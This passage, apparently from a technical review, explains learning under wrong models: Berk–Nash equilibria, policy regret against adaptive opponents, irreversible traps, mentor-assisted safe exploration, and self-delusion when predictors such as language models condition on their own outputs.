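2. The belief gives weight only to hypotheses whose average divergence, at those frequencies, is as low as possible.

If the learner's actions converge, they must converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the learner settles on one action, all its new data come from that action, so by Berk's argument its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the action's results. If no such belief made the action optimal, the learner would eventually switch.

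If the learner's model is correct, the best-fitting hypotheses predict the results of its usual actions perfectly, so a Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If the model is wrong, the learner may be mistaken even about the results of its usual actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, under mild conditions on the hypotheses. But the equilibrium may be a mixture of actions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour ever settles.

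### A monopolist who can't settle on a price

In an example that goes back to the economist Yaw Nyarko in 1991, a monopolist with no costs can charge either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist, however, believes that average sales are α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values are α = 42 and β = 4, both outside his ranges.

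| What he charges | Best-fitting α and β | Revenue he expects at 2 | Revenue he expects at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | 33 to 37 and 3.1 to 3.5 | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| 10 one time in 36 | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the seller always charges 2, only α = 40 and β = 3 give the right sales. With those values he expects to sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100, so he raises the price. If he always charges 10, several pairs of values fit his sales of 2 units, but all of them imply that he would earn at least 53 by charging 2, so he lowers the price and never settles on either one.

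He can keep using both only if he expects them to earn the same, which requires α = 12β. When he rarely charges 10, the best fit has α at its maximum of 40, so β must be 40/12, or 3.33. With α fixed at 40, the sales at the low price fit best with β = 3 and those at the high price with β = 3.8. The overall best fit is a weighted average of the two. An observation at the high price counts 25 times as much, because a change in β shifts predicted sales five times as far there and the divergence depends on the square of the error. If σ is the share of rounds in which he charges 10, then

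β = [3(1 − σ) + 3.8 × 25σ] / [(1 − σ) + 25σ].

Setting this equal to 10/3 gives σ = 1/36. This is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium.

He doesn't need to randomise to reach it. If he has charged 10 in less than 1/36 of past rounds, the best-fitting β is below 3.33, so he charges 10. If he has charged it more often than that, he charges 2. Esponda and Pouzo show that he never stops switching prices, but the share of rounds in which he charges 10 converges to 1/36.

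At that frequency he is wrong about sales at both prices. He expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price but sells 34, and he expects to sell 6.7 at the high price but sells 2. His average revenue is nevertheless exactly what he expects, (35 × 68 + 20)/36, or 66.7. The errors cancel because β minimises the average divergence only when the errors in predicted revenue average zero.

A real monopolist would probably notice the problem. In his model, sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, so sales of 2 at the high price are almost five standard deviations below what it predicts. The theory assumes that he never questions the model and only adjusts α and β. That is more plausible for someone with an unrecognised bias, or for a program with a fixed set of parameters, than for a firm that checks its forecasts.

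### Overconfidence

In other cases the wrong model produces no anomaly to notice. Esponda and Pouzo simplify a model by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, in which a worker's average output is

(ability + effort) × return.

The worker overrates her ability and never revises that belief, but she learns about the return from her output. Suppose her ability and the return are both 1, but she is sure her ability is 2. Effort *a* costs her *a*²/2, so the best level of effort equals the return.

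She starts with an effort of 1 and produces 2 on average. Since she thinks her ability and effort add up to 3, she concludes the return is only 2/3 and cuts her effort to match. Output falls to 1.67. She thinks her ability and effort now add up to 2.67, so she lowers her estimate of the return to 0.625. Each cut in effort makes ability a larger part of the total, so her mistake about ability distorts her estimate more. She settles at an effort of 0.618, where her output minus the cost of effort is 1.43, compared with 1.5 at the best effort.

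At that point she expects to produce 1.618 and does. She would see a discrepancy only if she varied her effort, because output would then change by more than she predicted. Even then she would revise her estimate of the return but not her opinion of herself.

A learner can make such errors even when it is willing to revise all of its beliefs. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), the learner allows for every straight-line relationship between its action and the outcome, including the true one. It has to keep varying its action to learn the slope, but as its beliefs settle, it varies its action less and so gets less information about the slope. For a wide range of smooth decision rules, the learner almost surely settles on a wrong slope. People with identical priors can become overconfident or underconfident depending on the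 outcomes they happen to see. Rules that aim for a fixed predicted outcome, much as the self-tuning regulators did, are an exception and may well lead to the truth.

A wrong model can still lead to the right choice. Suppose the tax on an income of *z* thousand dollars is *z*²/400 thousand, so someone who earns $60,000 pays $9,000. The average rate is 15%, but the rate on the next dollar is 30%. A person who believes in a single flat rate will estimate that rate at 15% and work too much. Another person believes that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. He is also wrong, but as his income varies around $60,000, the line that best fits his tax bills has a slope of 30%. Esponda and Pouzo show that he chooses the optimal amount of work, because his model is right about the rate on the next dollar and only that rate affects his decision.

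### When behaviour settles

An equilibrium in a single action still may not last. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) proves that actions can converge only to a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium. If several hypotheses tie for the best fit and predict different results for the action, the action must be optimal under each of them, not just under some belief about them. If a learner repeated the action forever, its beliefs would swing as they did about the coin, and it would at some point become almost certain of each tied hypothesis, including any that made a different action look better.

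Their example is another monopolist, who can charge any whole number from 3 to 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but he thinks they are spread either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts that 3/8 will buy and the high range predicts 5/8, so they fit equally well. Since 5 is the best price under the high range, charging 5 is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and the only one. But sooner or later an unlucky run of refusals convinces him of the low range, and he cuts the price to 4. At that price 3/4 of customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so he eventually goes back to 5.

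Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an action is "uniformly stable" exactly when it is the only best choice under every belief that best fits its results. A learner that starts with nearly all its weight on hypotheses that fit those results almost as well as possible will then settle on the action with probability close to 1.

Several actions can meet this condition at once. Suppose a seller and her competitor each produce 1 or 2 units, and the price is 4.5 minus their total output. The competitor sees her output before choosing, and produces 2 with probability 2/3 if she produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if she produces 2. She wrongly believes that the competitor's output doesn't depend on hers. Producing 2 earns her more on average, 2.33 against 1.83. But while she produces 1, the competitor averages 1.67 units, so she calculates that producing 2 would earn only 1.67, less than her current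 1.83. While she produces 2, she correctly prefers it. Whatever weights she starts with, as long as she rules out none of the probabilities for her competitor's output, she has some chance of settling permanently on either output.

Random exploration doesn't remove the problem. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyse Thompson sampling with two actions and two wrong hypotheses, each of which recommends a different action. There are three cases:

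- Each action produces data that favour the hypothesis recommending it. The learner settles on one of them, and chance determines which.
- Both actions produce data that favour the same hypothesis, and the learner settles on that one.
- Each action produces data that count against the hypothesis recommending it. The learner's beliefs fluctuate forever, like those of the monopolist who alternated between 2 and 10.

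In the last case the learner keeps taking the worse action in a fixed share of rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret also grows at this rate whenever the learner settles on a hypothesis under which the worse action looks better. If it settles on a wrong hypothesis that still ranks the two actions correctly, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

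Even a tiny misspecification can make learning fail completely. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii analysed a case in which someone repeatedly tests her own talent. Suppose she passes each test with probability 0.31 + talent × effort, where her talent is either 0.2 or 0.4, but she thinks the baseline is 0.30 instead of 0.31. She makes less effort as she becomes surer of her talent, since there is less to find out. Suppose her talent is 0.2 and she is so nearly certain of it that her effort has fallen to 0.05. She then passes 32% of the time. Under her model, she would pass 31% of the time if her talent were 0.2 and 32% if it were 0.4, so her results favour the wrong value. She ends up certain that her talent is 0.4 whatever it really is, and this would happen however small her error about the baseline was.

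Even when behaviour might not settle, we can limit where it can go. In more recent work, Esponda and Pouzo call an action "rationalizable" if it survives a repeated elimination. Each round keeps only the actions that are optimal under some belief that best fits the data generated by some mixture of the remaining actions, starting from all actions. They prove that every action the learner takes infinitely often survives. For the overconfident worker, the first round leaves efforts between 0.5 and 1, the second leaves 0.6 to 0.667, and further rounds narrow the range to 0.618, so her effort converges to 0.618 wherever she starts. For the monopolist with two prices, both prices survive.

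*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies this result to AI agents with wrong models of the world, and concludes that an agent is guaranteed to be safe only if all its rationalizable actions are acceptable. The theorem implies that an agent that meets this condition is safe in the long run, but not that other agents are unsafe, because an action can survive the elimination without the agent ever settling on it.

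### Why patience doesn't help

Planning ahead can lead a learner to try an untested option, but it doesn't help the overconfident worker. She is certain that the return is 0.618, so however patient she is, she expects to learn nothing from any experiment.

The general result requires weak identification, which means that all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions the learner takes. They may disagree about other actions. The condition holds for the worker and for the monopolist with two prices, because each has a single best-fitting hypothesis at equilibrium. It fails for the other monopolist at the price of 5.

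Under weak identification, the results of the learner's usual actions can't change the weights it gives the remaining hypotheses, so it values those actions only for their immediate payoff. An untried action might also provide information, which can only add to its value. If a patient learner still prefers its usual actions, they must have the highest immediate payoff. Esponda and Pouzo conclude that if a patient learner's action frequencies converge and weak identification holds at the limit, the limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as it would be for a short-sighted learner. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes that this kind of result applies to frequencies even when the actions themselves never converge. Without weak identification, the learner may need different beliefs to justify different actions, and the limit may be an equilibrium only in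 a looser sense.

Patience can still change whether the learner reaches a steady state. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack found cases in which a short-sighted learner reaches one but a patient learner never does, because it always sees some benefit in another experiment.

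## Environments that remember past actions

In most of the examples so far, an action's typical results did not depend on what the learner had done before. This no longer holds when an opponent remembers the learner's moves or when a mistake is permanent.

Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

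A learner who always defects earns 5 in one round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104, while one who always cooperates earns 300. Yet the defector has no regret, because the opponent cooperated once and defected 99 times, and always cooperating against those moves would have earned only 3. The cooperator has a regret of 200, because always defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500.

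A learner that keeps its regret low in this game earns little. Against any given move, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so a learner's regret is at least the number of times it cooperates. With these payoffs, Hedge's expected regret is at most about 294 over 10,000 rounds, so it cooperates less than 3% of the time on average. It earns at most about 1.1 a round, when it could have earned 3.

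### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret compares the learner's results with an impossible situation, in which the learner plays different moves but the opponent still reacts to the ones it actually made. A learner can therefore lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad, as the defector does.

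They write f*ₜ*(*x*₁, …, *xₜ*) for the loss in round *t*, which may depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret compares this with f*ₜ*(*x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁, *y*), the loss from switching to *y* in that round alone. Policy regret compares it with the loss from having played *y* all along:

policy regret = Σ f*ₜ*(*x*₁, …, *xₜ*) − the smallest value of Σ f*ₜ*(*y*, …, *y*) for any action *y*.

If the learner randomises, the first sum is an average. In the example, the defector's policy regret is 196 and the cooperator's is zero. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. It doesn't against tit-for-tat, where the cooperator has high ordinary regret despite having no policy regret.

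No learner can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose there are two actions, and the opponent picks the one the learner is more likely to take first. If the learner takes that action first, it incurs a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it incurs no loss. The learner's expected loss is therefore at least half the number of later rounds, while always playing the other action would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its later actions don't affect its loss.

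The opponent in this proof keeps reacting to the first move throughout the game. Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result for opponents whose reactions depend only on the learner's last *m* moves, where *m* is 1 for tit-for-tat. The learner divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, plays one action throughout each block, and gives the block's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as the loss from a single round. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the opponent's reactions depend only on the current action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always played it. Against tit-for-tat, a 74-round block of cooperation averages at least 2.9 a round and a block of defection at most 1.1, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

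If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then over T rounds the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + *m*T/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second term, which covers the rounds when the opponent still remembers an earlier block, but they increase the first term because the algorithm has fewer blocks to learn from. With a standard bandit algorithm, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. For two actions, *m* = 1 and a million rounds, the best block length is about 74, and the limit on policy regret is about 40,000, or 4% of the maximum loss. With only 100 rounds, the limit is over 90% of the maximum. In 2014 Ofer Dekel and three colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can do better than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, even against opponents who remember only one move.

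Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo had proposed a similar method in 2006 for choosing among experts, each of which can be a whole strategy. The learner follows one expert for a long stretch, records the average payoff, and usually returns to the expert with the best record. Arora and colleagues note that the analysis assumes that, at any point in the game, the learner can find out what an action is worth by repeating it for long enough. Tit-for-tat satisfies this assumption, since one cooperative move restores the opponent's cooperation, but an opponent who responds to a single defection by defecting forever violates it. After testing defection even once against that opponent, the learner loses 2 in almost every later round.

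### Two doors

The same problem arises without an opponent. Suppose a learner stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every round, the other leads to a room that gives no reward, and the learner can't leave either room once inside. The rewarding room is behind the left door in world 1 and behind the right door in world 2.

When the learner chooses, it has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it opens the left door with the same probability *p* in both. The best policy earns T over T rounds. The learner's expected policy regret is (1 − *p*)T in world 1 and *p*T in world 2. These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in at least one world.

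Waiting doesn't help, even if the learner can earn 0.5 a round by staying in the corridor. Its payoffs in the two worlds add up to 1 per round whether it is waiting (0.5 + 0.5) or has opened a door (1 + 0), so the two regrets still add up to T. More computing power doesn't help either, because the learner has no evidence to work with.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds and adds that algorithms designed for low regret in trap-free worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose a learner acts at random in 1% of rounds, and one of its ten actions is fatal. It then has a 0.1% chance of taking that action by accident in each round. The chance that it does so at least once is 63% over 1,000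 rounds and more than 99% over 5,000.

### Doing well from here on

Since low policy regret is impossible in general, theorists have looked for weaker goals, such as Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. But Leike shows that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable worlds.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) propose judging an agent by the value of its policy given the history so far. This value is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its policy's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every world in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, so it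 can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

An agent can fall into a trap and still meet both standards. Once it has gone through the wrong door, every policy has zero value, so its own policy is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps.

Even so, no agent that follows a deterministic rule can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, at least if it discounts future rewards in a computable way. Suppose each round's reward counts 10% less than the previous round's, and there are two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, and lever B gives none. If the agent keeps returning to B for three rounds in a row, its value drops to 0.5 × 0.9³, or 0.36, each time, so its shortfall from the optimal 0.5 never shrinks to zero. If it eventually stops doing this, consider another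 computable world that looks the same to the agent. In that world, from the time the agent stops, pulling B three times in a row would bring a reward of 1 in every later round. The agent's value stays at 0.5 when it could have been 0.9³, or 0.73.

An agent that randomises can avoid this dilemma. Suppose that in round *t* it pulls B with probability 1/*t*^(1/3), deciding afresh each time. The chance of three pulls in a row is about 1/*t*. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent will pull B three times in a row infinitely often. But the probability of exploring in each round shrinks to zero, and the loss of value shrinks with it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use this idea in an agent called Inq. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it never commits to finishing a long experiment. They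 prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, including random ones, provided it doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

Thompson sampling does commit to a hypothesis. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent follows each hypothesis it draws for long enough to cover most of the discounted future reward, as weighted at the time of the draw. The paper proves that this version is optimal "in mean", which allows serious mistakes forever as long as their probability shrinks to zero. Its counterexample to strong optimality is a two-step detour that leads nowhere in the true environment, but under some hypotheses will eventually lead to something better. After the first step, turning back has a value of 0.45 (with the same 10% discount), and finishing the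 detour has a value of at most 0.405. The agent infinitely often finishes the detour anyway, because it is still following a hypothesis under which the detour is worthwhile.

The goal is easier to reach if the agent considers fewer worlds. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality for optimistic agents with a finite class of hypotheses, and for some infinite classes. If the worlds are deterministic, it also proves a limit on the number of rounds in which the agent does much worse than it could. Each time the outcome is worse than the agent expected, the agent rules out a hypothesis, which can happen only a finite number of times. In the two-door problem, however, this agent simply picks a door and counts as optimal afterwards under this standard.

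### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that an asymptotically optimal agent that considers all computable worlds will eventually be destroyed or disabled if its world is dangerous enough. They assume that the true world offers no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1.

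The first step of the proof shows that a strongly optimal agent must carry out every plan that a program can carry out infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out one of these plans in such a situation only ten times. Some computable world matches the true one until the plan is carried out an eleventh time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never gets that far, so it never discovers which world it is in. In the second world, its value stays well below what it could get, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

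Suppose one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%. With probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed, unless at some point it loses the ability to carry out any such plan, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare incapacitation to a mental hospital where patients can't have pens, because a person who can't destroy themselves by any means has lost much of their ordinary freedom. They prove a slightly weaker version of this result for weakly optimal agents.

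Under the theorem, any event that stays within the agent's reach will eventually happen, whether good or bad. "Incapacitation" is a broad term that would apply even to an agent whose owners had fenced off every cliff. The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent could operate usefully for a long time before it is destroyed or incapacitated. Asymptotic optimality is still a poor goal, because it requires the agent to keep testing fatal plans however much evidence it has against them.

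AIXI avoids this outcome because it isn't asymptotically optimal. It may decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He realised he might be missing out on something enormous and would never find out.

### Worlds that forgive, and prior knowledge

One way to restore a guarantee about policy regret is to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues compare an agent that follows the best policy from the start with one that follows the worst policy for *t* − 1 rounds and then switches to the best. The world is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values shrinks to zero as *t* grows. In a recoverable world, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including one that uses Thompson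 sampling, has policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, provided its discounting meets some mild conditions.

Even a world in which every mistake can be undone may not meet this recoverability assumption. Suppose it takes ten rounds without reward to undo a mistake. With a 10% discount per round, those ten rounds contain 65% of the value the agent cares about, however old the agent is. The loss shrinks if the agent becomes more far-sighted over time. With a discount of 0.1% per round, the same mistake loses about 1% of the value. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues therefore suggest a discount under which the distance the agent looks ahead grows roughly with the square root of its age.

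Many other results assume that someone periodically returns the agent to its starting point. This is possible in a game or a simulator, but not in a hospital. Kosoy also points out that a simulation may leave out details of the physical world that turn out to be fatal.

A learner can also cope with traps if it knows enough about them beforehand. The two-door proof requires two possible worlds that differ in which door is the trap, and no evidence to distinguish them before the learner makes its irreversible choice. The proof fails if the learner's prior rules out one of the worlds or if a sign marks the good door. Plaut and colleagues describe research that gives the learner this kind of knowledge, either as an exact list of forbidden actions or as one policy known to be safe. But someone has to supply the knowledge, and a learner that has wrongly ruled out the true world will choose the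 trap, certain that it is safe.

Kosoy thinks the knowledge needed to avoid disaster is often available, since people already have it for any task they can do. It is difficult to pass on because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. An alternative to writing it down is to let the agent ask people.

### Asking a mentor

In Kosoy's "delegative" learning, the agent can either act or hand the decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every situation it must have at least a small chance ε of taking the best action. It may otherwise behave quite badly.

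Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both a world and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent discards hypotheses that become too improbable and uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose among the rest. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them; otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. At the two doors, it delegates once and sees the advisor open the left door. An advisor in world 2 would never do that, so the agent now knows which world it is in.

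If the agent plans about *h* rounds ahead, its total regret is of order *h*^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates is of order *h*^(1/4). For *h* = 100 million, that would be 1% of the maximum regret and 100 delegations, before counting the other factors. Those factors are large and include the number of hypotheses, N. The guarantee becomes meaningful only when *h* exceeds a quantity that grows slightly faster than N⁶. With two actions, ε = 10% and the most favourable values for the remaining factors, *h* must exceed about 500 rounds for two hypotheses and 28 million for ten. The proof also requires finitely many states and an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake.

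Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable worlds and lets a mentor take over when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They prove that the probability of asking for help falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps, using a mentor who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, Inq or Thompson sampling. However, the theorem doesn't ensure that Mentee is safe when it acts on its own. Like asymptotic optimality, it also compares policies only from the agent's current position.

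Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent whose goal is to avoid catastrophe. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Even a low average risk accumulates over many rounds. At 0.1% per round, the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is less than 1 in 20,000, so they require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. They also require the agent to ask the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

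The agent never observes the risks, so it has to learn from the mentor's choices. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. If the two situations are a distance *d* apart, the two actions differ in risk by at most L*d*, for some constant L.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help predict the safe action in any other section. With L = 1, the wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds with 1,000 requests for help, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of survival is roughly 1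 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived. A general proof shows that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run.

To avoid this, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in ordinary online prediction. The agent trains a version of Hedge to predict the mentor's choices, and follows the prediction only if the mentor has made the same choice in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Training limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each one can be.

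The 2025 paper allows other learning algorithms in place of Hedge and gives simpler bounds. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks are of order T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For *n* = 1 and a million rounds, the agent asks in about 3% of rounds and makes about 32 mistakes, each with an extra risk of at most 0.1%, for a total of about 3%. For *n* = 10, it asks in more than half of the rounds, and halving that share would take about four million times as many rounds. A medical image or a traffic scene needs far more than ten numbers, unless someone finds a very compact way to describe what matters in it.

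Plaut and colleagues then extend the result from safety to reward. In a world with infinitely many states and permanent mistakes, the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and so does the number of requests. They compare the agent with a mentor who acts alone from the same starting state, so this is a guarantee about policy regret. An agent that follows a poor mentor into a trap still satisfies the guarantee, and unlike Kosoy's agent, Plaut's is not guaranteed to ever outperform its mentor.

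### Promises about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the assumption that a hypothesis gives a probability for everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over observations, so it can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set.

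In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one hypothesis might be that the opponent always cooperates in the round after the learner does. It leaves open what the opponent does after the learner defects. Under this hypothesis, steady cooperation guarantees a payoff of 3 in every round after the first, and no other policy guarantees more in the long run. If the learner can learn all the hypotheses in its class, its average payoff will approach at least 3 against any opponent who fits this description, including opponents far too complicated for it to model. The true environment only has to satisfy one of the partial descriptions in the class, so the class doesn't need to contain a complete description of it.

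This helps with reactive opponents but not with traps, because the agent still has to be able to learn the class. If world 1 and world 2 are separate hypotheses, no agent can learn both, for the reason given in the two-door proof. If a single hypothesis contains both worlds, the agent can satisfy it, but only because the guaranteed reward is so low. No policy can guarantee an average of more than 0.5 a round across the two worlds. The agent gets that average by tossing a coin to choose a door, which still puts it in the room with no reward half the time.

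Guarantees about the rate of learning are also harder to prove than long-run guarantees. In 2024, Kosoy proved some rate guarantees for an infra-Bayesian version of bandit problems, which contain no traps.

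## Learners that read their own outputs

An agent that asks a mentor for help needs the mentor to be available while it acts. It is often easier to record an expert beforehand, train a program to predict the expert's next action, and then let the program do whatever it predicts. Engineers call this behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A language model works in much the same way, with people's writing as the recorded behaviour. The predictor is an open-loop learner during training, but once it runs on its own, it predicts from a history that includes its own outputs.

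### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use an example with two boxes to show what can go wrong. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The predictor learns from recordings that show which box the expert chose and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

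The predictor does well as long as it only watches. It gives each box a 50% chance of being chosen, and once the expert chooses box 1, it is certain that the prize is there. When it has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, because it expects the expert to choose each box half the time. If it picks box 1 and reasons from this choice as it did from the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one, but half the time it finds a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

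The correction is to treat the predictor's own action as an intervention. Write θ for the hidden fact (here, where the prize is), *a* for the action and *o* for what the predictor then observes. The notation do(*a*) means that something outside the modelled process set the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The two update rules are:

- Action as evidence: P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)
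- Action as intervention: P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

The second rule leaves out P(*a* | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action. Before the box is open there is no *o*, so the first rule gives box 1 a weight of ½ × 1 and box 2 a weight of ½ × 0, while the second leaves both at ½. If a frog then appears, both weights under the first rule are zero and can't be normalized into probabilities. Under the second rule, all the weight goes to box 2, where the prize is.

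The predictor can apply the second rule only if it knows what causes what. If someone always put the prize in whichever box the expert chose, the recordings would look the same, but the predictor would be right to be certain of the prize's location after making its own choice.

AIXI avoids self-delusion because its hypotheses don't model how it chooses its actions, so P(*a* | θ) is not part of the calculation. The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues deliberately treat their actions as evidence, which makes more sense when they face copies of themselves. The predictor's random pick, by contrast, is unrelated to where the prize is.

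Ortega and colleagues also simulate a machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the predictor pulls lever 3, a payout should triple the odds that lever 3 is best rather than lever 1, and a failure should cut them to a third. But if the predictor counts its own pull as evidence, each pull of lever 3 also multiplies the odds by six, so even a failure doubles them.

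In one run, such a predictor pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and got only five payouts, although lever 1 was the best. The payouts alone favoured lever 1 over lever 3 by about 20,000 to one, but the first rule gives odds of about 30 billion to one in favour of lever 3 from the same history. This run is unusual, since even a predictor that was certain about lever 3 should pull it only 60% of the time, as the expert would. The predictor settled mainly on a wrong lever in two of the three runs with the first rule, but found lever 1 in all three runs with the second. Ortega and colleagues point out that acting under the second rule is a form of Thompson sampling, in which the predictor draws a hypothesis and does what the expert would do if it were true.

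Self-delusion matters little if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact, but it matters more if they are ambiguous. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". As the model continues, it reads its own guess as something a well-informed person might have written, so it repeats the claim with more confidence.

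### When the right answer is sometimes shown

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) applies the intervention rule to a class of hypotheses like the one in Solomonoff induction. Each hypothesis is a program that generates a whole interaction, including the agent's outputs. The agent draws its next output from the weighted mixture of these programs, and only the world's responses change the weights.

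The main theorem concerns a world that keeps posing questions. After each one, a coin toss decides whether the world shows the answer or the agent has to supply it. The agent's error is the KL divergence of its answer probabilities from those of the answer the world would have shown. If the true world has prior weight *w*, and the odds that the agent has to answer are never more than *r* to 1, then

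total expected error on the agent's answers ≤ *r* ln(1/*w*).

With *w* = 2⁻¹⁰ and a fair coin, the limit is 6.9 nats. If the agent must answer three questions in four, *r* is 3 and the limit is 20.8. When every question has a single right answer, the agent's expected number of wrong answers is also at most about 21, however many questions it faces.

The agent must predict without knowing how the coin will land, so its expected error on a question is the same either way. The answers shown are part of the world's output, so the dominance argument limits the total error on them to ln(1/*w*). Questions the agent has to answer come up at most *r* times as often as questions whose answers are shown, so the total error on them is at most *r* times as large.

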